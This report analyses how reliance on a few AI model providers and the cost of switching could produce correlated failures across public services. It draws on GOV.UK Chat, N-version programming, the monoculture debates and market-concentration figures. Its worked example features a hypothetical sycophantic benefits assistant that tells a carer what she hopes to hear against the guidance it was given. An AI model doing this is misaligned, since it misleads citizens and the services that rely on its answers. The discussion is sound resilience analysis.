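# Switching costs, provider concentration and correlated AI failure in public services

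## The argument and what it assumes

Public bodies have begun to run services on general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, from summarising a case file to answering a citizen's question. Few organisations can make such a model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), so a tax office or a council will normally build on a model that a company has already trained. Many services can therefore end up relying on one company's model without anyone choosing that outcome.

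If a few companies supply the models and leaving one of them is expensive, a flaw in one company's model could appear in many public services at once, and those services would be unable to switch quickly. Two possible remedies are to adopt rules that make switching easier and to keep a freely downloadable model in reserve.

Some clear statements of the worry come from insurance and finance. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn insurers that a flaw at one of the three largest companies could spread quickly to every application that uses its models. In financial regulation, *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) says that concentration "converts individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability". Neither work is about benefits offices, and both discuss several kinds of problem together, so the argument needs some explanation before it can be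 applied to public services, and to alignment in particular.

### From the citizen to the model

Suppose a council runs an AI assistant that answers questions about benefits. A woman who looks after her father asks it whether she can take a part-time job without losing her carer's payment.

The answer to her question is generated by a model, a neural network made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers that set these strengths, called weights, so that the model's output fits the training objective better. Nobody writes in a rule about carers. How the model responds to her question depends on the weights and the text that arrives with the question, so two services that run the same weights start from the same tendencies.

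The provider is the company that trains the model and controls its weights, updates and terms of access. The host is the company whose computers run the model, which may also be the provider. The deployer is the organisation that builds a service on the model, in this case the council.

The UK government has a real system with this division of labour. The Government Digital Service (GDS) deploys GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about official guidance. In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions on subjects from tax to benefits to visas, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The system's official record, *GOV.UK Chat*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, names the AI company Anthropic as provider of the language model and Amazon Web Services as host. GOV.UK Chat is more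 cautious than the invented assistant. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) lists, as one of its safeguards, that it does not try to give advice.

If the council copied the GDS design, the woman's question would take roughly this route:

1. The council's software checks the question for personal data, such as a phone number or a card number, and rejects it if it finds any.
2. The software sends the question to the model on the host's computers, and the model sorts it: a greeting, say, or a request to decline, or a question that official guidance can answer.
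3. A different model converts the question into numbers that represent its meaning, and a search finds passages of guidance with a similar meaning.
4. The language model receives the question, the passages and an instruction to answer only from those passages. It writes an answer.
5. A language model checks the answer for tone, quality and out-of-bounds advice. Only then does the woman see it, with links to the pages behind it.

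The council controls much of this. It chooses the pages, writes the instructions, sets the checks and does its own testing. The Government Digital Service (GDS) explained in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that its staff judged the system on six criteria, including factual accuracy and whether answers kept to the retrieved guidance, and had outside testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But the council does not control the model's weights. According to DSIT, GDS does not train its model, and constantly watches for updates or changes that might affect the service.

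Even the deployer's own safeguards can also depend on the provider. The only language model on DSIT's list was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and the listed tasks included sorting questions, writing answers and helping to check them. A model that helps to check its own answers may miss the errors it made in writing them.

### Three kinds of failure

An alignment failure occurs when a model that is working and available pursues or expresses something its developers and deployers did not intend. Suppose the provider trains a new version partly on users' ratings, and users give high ratings to welcome news. The new version tends to give the answers people hope for, which researchers call sycophancy. It answers that the woman can take the job and keep her payment, although the passage it received gives an earnings limit she would exceed.

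An ordinary mistake doesn't come from such a bias. For example, if the council's index still holds last year's page and the assistant quotes last year's limit, the model has used the text it had as everyone wanted.

In a loss of access, the model becomes unavailable. For example, the provider retires the version the council uses before the council has finished testing the replacement, and the woman gets an error message for a week. An outage at the host, or a legal or commercial cut-off, would look the same to her.

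A fix for one of these failures may do nothing for another. Correcting the outdated page fixes the mistake but not the sycophancy, because in that case the correct page was already available. A second provider on standby restores the service after a loss of access, even if its model is no better aligned. It doesn't help with the mistake, because the second model would read the same outdated page. It helps with sycophancy only if somebody notices the problem and the second model doesn't have the same tendency.

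Noticing a failure may be the hardest part. An error message is obvious, but Trout and colleagues observe that AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, often fail silently. The system appears to work normally while its output is plausible and wrong. A plain question-and-answer assistant can fail in the same way. Keeping a fixed copy of the old model's weights would protect the council against the model's retirement and unwelcome updates, but it would also preserve any flaws the copy already had.

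Other writers draw the line between misalignment and mistake in different places. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, limits misalignment to harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and classes harm caused unknowingly as a mistake. The paper acknowledges that this definition is narrower than those in much of the literature. Under it, the flattering assistant is misaligned only if it in some sense "knows" that its answer is wrong, which a council has no practical way to establish. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses a much broader definition in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It counts any divergence between a system's outputs and the intended standards as misalignment, and lists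 hallucinations (confident but inaccurate answers) among the contributing factors, so nearly every wrong answer could qualify.

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. This definition suits public services better, because a deployer can look for a propensity by testing many similar questions. A rough way to tell a mistake from misalignment is to ask whether the system would have answered correctly with the right information, but some cases are both. If training rewards a confident guess over an admission of ignorance, an invented benefit rule is a mistake and also a result of a badly chosen training objective.

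### The argument in six premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Public services rely on few providers.
2. Switching costs keep them there.
3. Services that share a provider fail together.
4. Failing together is worse than failing separately.
5. Making it easier to switch would reduce this.
6. An open-weight fallback would supply independence at an acceptable risk.

Premises 1 to 4 are a diagnosis, and someone could accept all of it while rejecting both remedies. Premise 2 fits oddly in the diagnosis, because services that share a provider by choice are just as exposed to its faults as services that stay because of switching costs. Switching costs matter mostly for premise 5, because lowering them will not lead any services to move if something else is keeping them in place.

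Premise 1 would be false if a count of public services, weighted by how many people use them, showed that use was spread over many providers, none with a large share. The count would have to record who provides the model behind each service, because ten software suppliers could all depend on one provider, while a single large contractor could use five. *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the UK government developed Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, in-house, but that it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

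Premise 2 is harder to test than it looks. A switching cost is what a deployer must spend or give up to move to another provider. Lock-in means staying because of that cost when the deployer would otherwise prefer to go. A council that stays with its provider is therefore not evidence of lock-in, since it may be content. Public bodies that move quickly and cheaply when a better model appears would be evidence against the premise, as would bodies that would stay even if moving cost nothing. GOV.UK Chat started on the technology behind ChatGPT and later changed to Anthropic's Claude, as Civil Service World reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. It changed before opening to the general public. The Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities collect estimates of the cost and time of switching between AI services, and found little sign that financial authorities were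 examining substitutability in depth.

Evidence against premise 3 would be that failures coincide no more often among services with a common provider than among services with different ones. This could happen for two reasons. First, services with the same provider might not share faults. Trout and colleagues point out that providers maintain several model families with different failure modes, and that most application developers keep backups with other providers. Second, services with different providers might also fail together, because separately developed models can process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues raise. The second would be much worse, because changing provider would then do little to make a service's failures independent of failures elsewhere.

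Measuring any of this requires a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree "too much" rests on an assumption about how much independent models would agree, and on the choice of models and questions. If the rules on carers' payments are badly written, ten unrelated models may all get them wrong, and this would not be evidence of a shared fault. The kind of failure also matters. *The AI Resilience Gap* lists a correlated failure, a systematic bias, an availability incident and an exploited vulnerability as separate events that would affect every firm relying on a model at the same time. If fifty services went offline on the same day, that would support premise 3 for loss of access but leave open whether it holds for alignment failures.

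Premise 4 compares the harm from wrong answers that are bunched together with the harm from the same number of wrong answers scattered. It would be false if bunched errors did no more harm, for instance because citizens recovered just as easily and offices coped just as well. It would also be undermined if bunched errors were discovered so much sooner that they did less harm in total. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise serious objections to the premise in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Their subject is monoculture, in which a single algorithm makes all decisions of a certain type, and their main example is hiring. They argue that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm, and that a shared algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect and remove. It is unclear how far this applies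 to benefits advice, because jobs are limited in number and correct answers about a carer's payment are not.

Premise 5 would be false if switching costs became low and failures still coincided as much as before. Services might stay with one provider because its model suits them best, all move to the same new provider, or spread out across models that share the old fault. Deployers can also switch away from a fault only after someone has found it. If alignment failures typically did most of their damage before anyone noticed, faster switching would prevent little of it.

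Premise 6 requires definitions of "open-weight model" and "fallback". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download, so that others can reuse, modify or adapt it. A deployer can store such a model on its own computers, which the Financial Stability Board says can reduce dependence on particular providers. A fallback is a second model kept ready in case the first one fails or its provider withdraws it.

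The premise claims that the reserve model fails independently of the model it replaces and that the risk of running it is acceptable. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. The first would be false if the reserve model made the same errors on the same questions as the model it replaced. This could happen through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The second would be false if running the reserve model did more harm than switching the assistant off and sending people to a telephone line or the official pages. A deployer would have to choose this comparison in advance, because otherwise almost any result could pass as acceptable.

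## Correlated failure, and when it is worse than scattered failure

Failures in different services are correlated when they coincide more often than they would by chance. They may have a common cause, meaning one fault or event that makes several services fail, such as a bad update to a model they all use. Correlation can also arise without any single fault, because some questions are hard for every system.

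Correlation does not change the average number of failures. If 20 agencies each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the expected number failing is 0.2, whether they fail together or separately. Failing together concentrates the failures in rare months when all 20 agencies fail, instead of spreading them over many months as single failures. Premise 4, that failing together is worse than failing separately, therefore needs a reason why one month with 20 failures does more harm than 20 months with one failure each.

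### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose N services each fail with probability p, and any two of them have correlation r, which is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number failing, a measure of how far that number tends to stray from its average, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The part before the square bracket is the variance if services fail independently, with each contributing p(1 − p). The bracket accounts for correlation between pairs. Each service could fail alongside N − 1 others, and each of those adds r times p(1 − p) to the variance. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of services, so even a weak correlation matters when N is large. With 20 services, a correlation of 0.05 nearly doubles the variance, and a correlation of 1 multiplies it by 20.

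Suppose each provider used by the 20 agencies fails in 1% of months, and every agency using that provider fails with it. To compare the arrangements, suppose also that harm grows with the square of the number of agencies that fail at once, so one failure counts as 1 and 20 simultaneous failures count as 400.

With one shared provider, there is a 1% chance each month of a harm of 400, so the expected harm is 4.0. With three independent providers serving 8, 6 and 6 agencies, the harms from single failures are 64, 36 and 36, which add up to 136, and 1% of that is 1.36. The rare months in which two or three providers fail together raise the expected harm to about 1.4. With 20 independent providers, the expected harm falls to 0.24, but at least one agency is affected by a failure in 18% of months.

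| Arrangement | Expected number failing | Chance of some failure | Expected squared harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared provider | 0.2 | 1% | 4.0 |
| Three independent providers (8, 6 and 6 agencies) | 0.2 | 3% | 1.4 |
| Twenty independent providers | 0.2 | 18% | 0.24 |
| Three providers, half of each one's risk in common | 0.2 | 2% | 2.7 |
| One shared provider that is safer (0.5%) | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
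| The safer provider for 8 agencies, two riskier ones (1.5%) for 6 and 6 | 0.22 | 3.5% | 1.4 |

The fourth row drops the assumption that the three providers are independent. Half of each provider's risk comes from a cause common to all three, such as the same flawed training data. That shared cause contributes 0.5% of 400, or 2.0, and the providers' separate faults add about 0.7. Splitting the agencies among three providers still helps, but only half as much as it did when the providers were assumed to be independent.

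In the last two rows, the case for spreading agencies out is weaker because the popular provider is also the most reliable. It fails in 0.5% of months, while its two rivals each fail in 1.5%. Moving 12 agencies to the rivals lowers the squared harm from about 2.0 to 1.4, but it more than doubles the expected number of failures. The split does less harm only if harm grows with the number of agencies failing at once raised to a power of more than about 1.7.

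Nobody has measured that power for public services, and squaring is only a convenient choice. The example also treats a failure as all or nothing. A model with an alignment failure would more likely fail on some questions but not others, so two agencies using the same model might suffer very differently.

### What engineers learned about independence

Engineers have long used redundancy to guard against failure, but it depends on the redundant parts failing independently. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, which run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each of three versions independently fails once in a thousand runs, two or more will fail together about three times in a million runs.

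*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each of the 27 programs the students wrote passed 200 random acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

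Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on about 126 cases, so joint failures were roughly ten times as common as expected by chance.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, a method that works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one university cannot explain them.

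Knight and Leveson's experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it was useless. They also suggested that compilers and testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily than mistakes that several programmers make. If that is right, testing two systems more thoroughly will increase the share of their remaining faults that they have in common.

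Two AI systems can fail together even if their developers have no contact. Suppose two benefits assistants each get 5% of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. But if all the errors fell on the hardest tenth of questions, and each assistant were independently wrong on half of those, both would be wrong on 2.5% of all questions, ten times as many. In general, the chance of joint failure equals the product of the two average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when both systems find the same inputs difficult. In this example, the covariance accounts for 2.25 of the 2.5 percentage points. The formula comes from Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies it to AI models that write and check software.

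Redundancy can still help when systems do not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Joint failures were again more common than independence would imply, with 429 cases against an expected 115. But letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. A trio fails only if at least two of its members do, so voting removed the effect of faults found in only one program but not of faults that several shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

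It is also very hard to confirm from observing real services that providers fail independently. Two independent providers that each fail in 1% of months would fail in the same month about once in 800 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that where life-critical software must fail extremely rarely, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. A public body that buys from two providers for resilience is therefore mostly assuming that their failures are independent.

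### The quarrel over software monoculture

Security researchers had the same argument about operating systems in the 2000s. In September 2003, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. As eWeek recalled in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, they warned of "massive, cascading failures" and wanted society to depend less on one company's operating system. The word "monoculture" is a comparison with farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

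Bruce Schneier, one of the co-authors, later listed flaws in the argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), on the blog Schneier on Security, he pointed out that running one system is cheaper, and that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by less expert people. He also thought that two systems bring very little diversity compared with the millions of different genomes in a plant species. And because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, adding a different system can give attackers another way in.

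That last objection applies if, for example, all 20 agencies can read the same database of citizens' records, because a breach at any one of them may expose everything. The relevant risk is then the chance of at least one failure, which rises from 1% with one provider to 3% with three and 18% with 20. If each agency's failure harms only its own users, the objection is much weaker. Schneier's doubt about the value of two systems also looks too strong outside security. With squared harm and independent failures, dividing the agencies equally between two providers would cut the expected harm from 4.0 to about 2.0.

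Computer scientists Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider wrote in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that the usual view of software monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads". They recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which software varies the copies of a program so that an attack on one copy does not work on all of them.

An AI provider might try to protect agencies from shared errors by training several versions of a model on the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out mathematically when this would help, for models that sort cases into two classes. Training involves some randomness, and if an error depends mainly on that randomness, training again can produce a version without the error. If the error comes from a gap in the data, every version will tend to have it. Suppose one claimant in a thousand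 belongs to a group with unusual circumstances. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case no amount of retraining on the sample will teach a model about them. With 5,000 cases, the chance falls below 1%.

### Can sharing an accurate algorithm make decisions worse?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that algorithmic monoculture could do harm even without the breakdowns that worried the engineers, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than anything it replaces.

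For example, suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same three candidates. Candidate A is worth 10 to either firm, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but the firms do not know this. Each firm has its own assessor, who ranks the candidates correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. A vendor offers both firms an algorithm that ranks them correctly 85% of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

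If both firms use the algorithm, they have the same list. When the list is right, they hire A and B, for a total of 11, and when it is backwards, they hire C and B, for a total of 1. The average total is 9.5. If each firm relies on its own assessor, they miss candidate A only when both assessors are wrong, which happens 9% of the time, compared with 15% under the algorithm. This raises the average total to about 9.7. Each firm would still do better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm did, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

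Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen however good the private assessors are, provided the errors in the rankings meet two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second on that list. Second, a firm choosing second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking. They compare the situation to a committee with two posts to fill. Under the first condition, the committee should fill one post and rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day, because the new ranking can correct a mistake in the first.

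The losses in their examples are small. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire was 0.551 when all the firms used the algorithm and 0.552 when none did. In another case the loss was about 4%. Sharing an algorithm makes no difference for some kinds of error and can help with others. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that in a more general version of the model, the best achievable total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own source of advice.

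That limit is less reassuring for alignment failures, because it holds only if every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If sources can break this condition without restriction, the possible loss is unlimited. A model with a systematic tendency could well break it for certain people by ranking them wrongly more often than not.

### Exclusion, and the reply to it

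In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman object to monoculture for a different reason. If every employer screens applications with the same algorithm, someone it wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. If employers used different algorithms, the next one might judge the application differently. Cohen and colleagues describe the same worry in terms of "tries", where an applicant who approaches several firms may get closer to a single try.

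Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left out whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. They add that the person the first firm ranks second may be the next firm's first choice, since the top candidate has already gone. They accept that more people would succeed under diverse algorithms if each firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but point out that this implicitly assumes extra jobs.

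Many public services, however, do use a fixed threshold. A carer who meets the conditions for a payment is entitled to it, however many other carers also qualify. If she wrongly loses it, nobody else receives it in her place, so sharing a model can increase the total number of people excluded. Hedden and Raghavan concede something like this for film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Their reply is much stronger for public services with a fixed number of places, such as social housing or a popular school.

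Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of diverse information more seriously. They describe a model by Peng and Garg in which many firms compete for applicants, each using its own imperfect algorithm. If extreme errors are rare enough, the chance that only the best applicants find jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms grows, because a strong applicant is almost certain to impress some firm. If extreme errors are common, jobs increasingly go to applicants whom some algorithm happens to overrate, and in the limit the outcome is no better than a random draw. The model also assumes that the algorithms err independently, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible.

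In their simulations, averaging all the firms' assessments into one shared score produced better hires than separate assessments did, and both beat an ordinary shared algorithm. The harm therefore comes from losing information, and a monoculture that pools many independent judgements need not lose any. They doubt this remedy would be practical, because someone still has to collect all those judgements.

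The objection they find most compelling concerns exploration, which means trying uncertain options to learn about them. An algorithm that always picks the option that looks best may never produce the evidence that another is better. Separate algorithms make different early mistakes, so at least one is more likely to find the better option. Fraud checks are a plausible public example. A benefits office learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates, so if every office uses the same model to choose which claims to investigate, no office may ever learn about the kinds of claim the model leaves out. Checking a few claims at random would fix much of this, with or without a second provider.

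Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This argument applies poorly to government, because a council gains no market share by noticing that the model every other council uses misjudges carers, and the carers cannot take their claims to a rival council.

### Which public services suffer more when failures bunch

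The clearest case is a service with a limited backup. Suppose the 20 agencies have an emergency telephone team that can take over the work of five of them. If all 20 agencies share one provider and it fails, 15 have no cover. Over time this averages 0.15 uncovered agencies a month. With three independent providers, a failure usually leaves one or three agencies without cover, and the average falls to about 0.05. With 20 independent providers it is practically zero. The difference comes from the limit on the team's capacity, so it doesn't depend on assuming that harm grows with the square of the number of agencies affected.

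A larger team could be an alternative to changing providers. By the same calculation, a team able to take over eight agencies, the size of the largest group in the three-provider arrangement, would cover nearly every failure under that arrangement. With a single provider, the team would have to be able to take over all 20. Whether a larger team costs less than a second and third provider will vary from place to place.

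A telephone team helps most when people lose access, because people who get an error message know they need to call. If a sycophantic assistant wrongly tells carers they can keep their payments, there is no rush of calls. Agencies face a surge of work later, when they discover the error and have to reassess cases, recover overpayments and hear appeals. If 20 agencies discover it together, they will compete for the same caseworkers and tribunals.

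Correlated failure is also worse than scattered failure when people need a second opinion. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10% of valid claims of some unusual kind, and a reviewer reconsiders every refusal. If the reviewer uses an independent model with the same error rate, only 1% of the valid claims stay refused. If the reviewer uses the same model and follows its advice, the figure stays near 10%. A benefits office and the body that hears appeals against its decisions could therefore lose much of the benefit of review by sharing a model. Agencies that never deal with the same person don't face this problem.

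Some public services send people to places that can fill up, such as clinics or shelters. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same carrier, which could not serve them all. Over the following days, rising prices and full lorries pushed some demand elsewhere. Mixing models from three providers had no clear effect on crowding, but showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third. Free public services have no rising prices to spread demand, so live information about capacity may matter even more for them, possibly more than the choice of provider.

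In many other services, the total harm is the sum of the harms from each failure, whether or not the failures happen at the same time. If the AI assistants at 20 museums give the wrong opening hours on the same Saturday, the disappointed visitors are about as badly off as they would have been on 20 different Saturdays. For these services, premise 4 is false, and the safest provider is the best choice even if everyone uses it.

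### When sharing a fault is an advantage

A fault can also be fixed sooner when agencies share it. Suppose each affected agency has a 5% chance per week of noticing a subtle fault in its assistant. An agency with a separate fault would take 20 weeks on average to find it. If 20 agencies share one fault and tell each other what they find, the chance that at least one notices is 64% a week, and the average delay is about a week and a half. The provider can then fix the fault for all of them with one repair. The shared fault would cause about 31 agency-weeks of wrong answers, compared with 400 for 20 separate faults.

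An advantage of that size could outweigh considerable clustering of failures, but the calculation makes two assumptions that favour sharing. The first is that agencies report problems to a place where somebody compares them. A council that treats each complaint as a local mistake will not notice that 19 others have had the same complaint. The second is that each agency has an independent chance of noticing the error. If the wrong answer is plausible enough to fool one caseworker, it may fool the others too, and 20 agencies would then be little more likely to catch it than one.

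Using different systems can help find faults, because the systems sometimes disagree. Knight and Leveson note that supporters of N-version programming wanted to test programs by running two versions on many inputs and investigating any differences in the outputs. This method misses faults that both versions share, and two agencies using the same model would tend to share its errors. An agency could get some of the benefit of diversity without switching providers by regularly sending a sample of its questions to another provider's model and having staff investigate the disagreements.

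## Provider concentration: how much rests on how few

Provider concentration is how much agencies rely on a few providers. Counting providers is a poor way to measure it, because the count doesn't show how many agencies each one serves. Three providers might split 20 agencies 8, 6 and 6, or 18, 1 and 1. If the largest provider failed, 8 agencies would lose service in the first case and 18 in the second.

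### An index that is also a probability

Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which takes account of how uneven the shares are. It is the sum of the squares of each provider's percentage share. A market with a single provider scores 10,000. The 8–6–6 split has shares of 40%, 30% and 30% and scores 3,400, while the 18–1–1 split scores 8,150.

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen units of use share a provider. If one provider serves 40% of the agencies, the chance that two randomly chosen agencies both use it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The other two providers serve 30% each, so each adds 0.09, for a total of 0.34.

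The same number drives the expected squared harm from the previous section. When a provider with a share s of N agencies fails, it stops sN of them, and the squared harm is s²N². If each provider fails independently with probability p, and H is the index as a fraction, the expected squared harm is

N²[p(1 − p)H + p²].

The small p² term accounts for months in which several providers happen to fail together. For 20 agencies and a 1% failure rate, the formula becomes 3.96H + 0.04, which gives 4.0 for one shared provider and 1.4 for the 8–6–6 split, as before. Apart from the constant 0.04, harm is proportional to the index.

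The proportionality breaks down if some providers are less reliable than others or if they share a cause of failure.

### What the market figures show

Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes general-purpose language models as an oligopoly. It cites shares among business customers at the end of 2025 of 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. The squares of these shares add up to 2,770, and the remaining 12% could add at most 144. Two randomly chosen dollars therefore had about a 28% chance of going to the same provider, which is between the chances for three and four providers of equal size.

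The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. That threshold helps officials decide which mergers might harm competition. The expected harm from correlated failure rises steadily with the index, with no jump at 1,800.

The shares come from *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Tully and colleagues surveyed about 500 decision-makers at US businesses, asked what share of their AI workloads used each model, weighted the answers by scale of use and compared the results with published financial figures. Brookings applies the shares to all $37 billion that businesses spent on generative AI, but the shares cover only spending on access to language models, which is part of a category that Tully and colleagues put at $12.5 billion.

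Menlo Ventures is also a major investor in Anthropic and led one of its funding rounds, according to Dataconomy, so its ranking of the companies calls for caution. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival venture capital firm a16z, ranks them differently and puts OpenAI at about 56% of spending. That share alone would contribute 3,136 to the index. The two firms disagree about who leads, but both sets of figures show a highly concentrated market.

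Concentration seems to have increased since. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), published in November, gives Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, which raises the index to at least 4,067.

| Source | What it measures | Largest shares | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues | Business spending on access to models, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| a16z | Business spending by provider | OpenAI 56% | 3,136 |
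| Menlo Ventures | Business spending on access to models, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,067 |

A market can stay highly concentrated even when its leading company changes. Tully and colleagues estimate that in 2023 OpenAI had 50% of the market, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives a concentration index of at least 2,693. By 2025 a different company led, but this minimum had hardly changed. The next section considers whether public bodies could switch providers as easily.

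Spending is also an imperfect measure of use. Menlo Ventures found that models anyone can download, which it calls open-source, accounted for 4% of spending but 19% of usage. If closed models split the other 81% of usage in the same proportions as they split spending, the index for 2026 would fall from about 4,070 to somewhere between 2,900 and 3,300, depending on how many developers made the open models. Usage would then be noticeably less concentrated than spending, but still concentrated.

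A bigger problem is that these figures mostly describe software companies. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) analysed payments by US businesses that use the spending platform Ramp. He found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending he could assign to a department. Tully and colleagues estimated the 2025 market for AI applications built specifically for government at $350 million, less than 1% of total business spending on generative AI. Every public service in a country could therefore change provider without much effect on the market shares.

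### The layers underneath a service

An AI service depends on several layers of supply. Chips do the computing, and the host, usually a cloud company, owns the computers that contain them. The model runs on those computers, and an application lets caseworkers or citizens use the model. Each layer has its own suppliers and its own concentration index.

A fault in any layer (chips, cloud, model or application) can cut off access, but an alignment failure usually starts in the model. Two agencies that run the same model can therefore share an alignment failure even if they use different clouds. If they run different models on the same cloud, they can lose access together, but sharing a cloud doesn't make the models more likely to give the same bad advice.

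Even the ranking of companies can differ from layer to layer. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported a survey on agent platforms, the software that organises the steps an AI agent takes. Of 162 businesses that named a main platform, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's. Anthropic leads Menlo Ventures' figures for spending on models, but here it is well behind OpenAI and Google. The index for these shares is at least 1,770.

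Public bodies that buy applications from different companies can depend on the same model without knowing it. Suppose a council buys a letter-writing tool from one software company, a hospital buys an appointment assistant from another, and both companies pay for access to the same model. If the buyers didn't ask which model the products use, their contracts may not name it, and either supplier might change models later. A flaw in the shared model could affect both the council's letters and the hospital's appointments, even though a list of their suppliers would show nothing in common.

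Even a company that develops its own AI models can depend on a competitor's model through another company's product. Brookings describes how xAI used the coding tool Cursor to help train its models. Cursor provided the service with Anthropic's Claude, and in January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI's access.

Suppose ten software companies each supply 10% of a country's public services, so the index for applications is 1,000. If six of them build on one model provider and the other four each use a different one, the index for models is 4,000. Unless software companies spread their own use over several providers, the model index can't be lower than the application index, because the square of a combined share is larger than the sum of the separate squares.

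Most business use of AI goes through a supplier of this kind. Tully and colleagues found that US businesses bought applications for 76% of their AI uses in 2025 and built their own for the rest. Building an application in-house doesn't remove the dependence on a model provider. The UK government built its Consult tool in-house, for example, and it relies on OpenAI.

### What regulators have counted in finance

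The most detailed official evidence comes from finance, which is mostly private, but almost everyone needs it to be paid or to buy food. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth in a series of surveys conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, 105 of them in full, and the regulators said the results describe only the participating firms.

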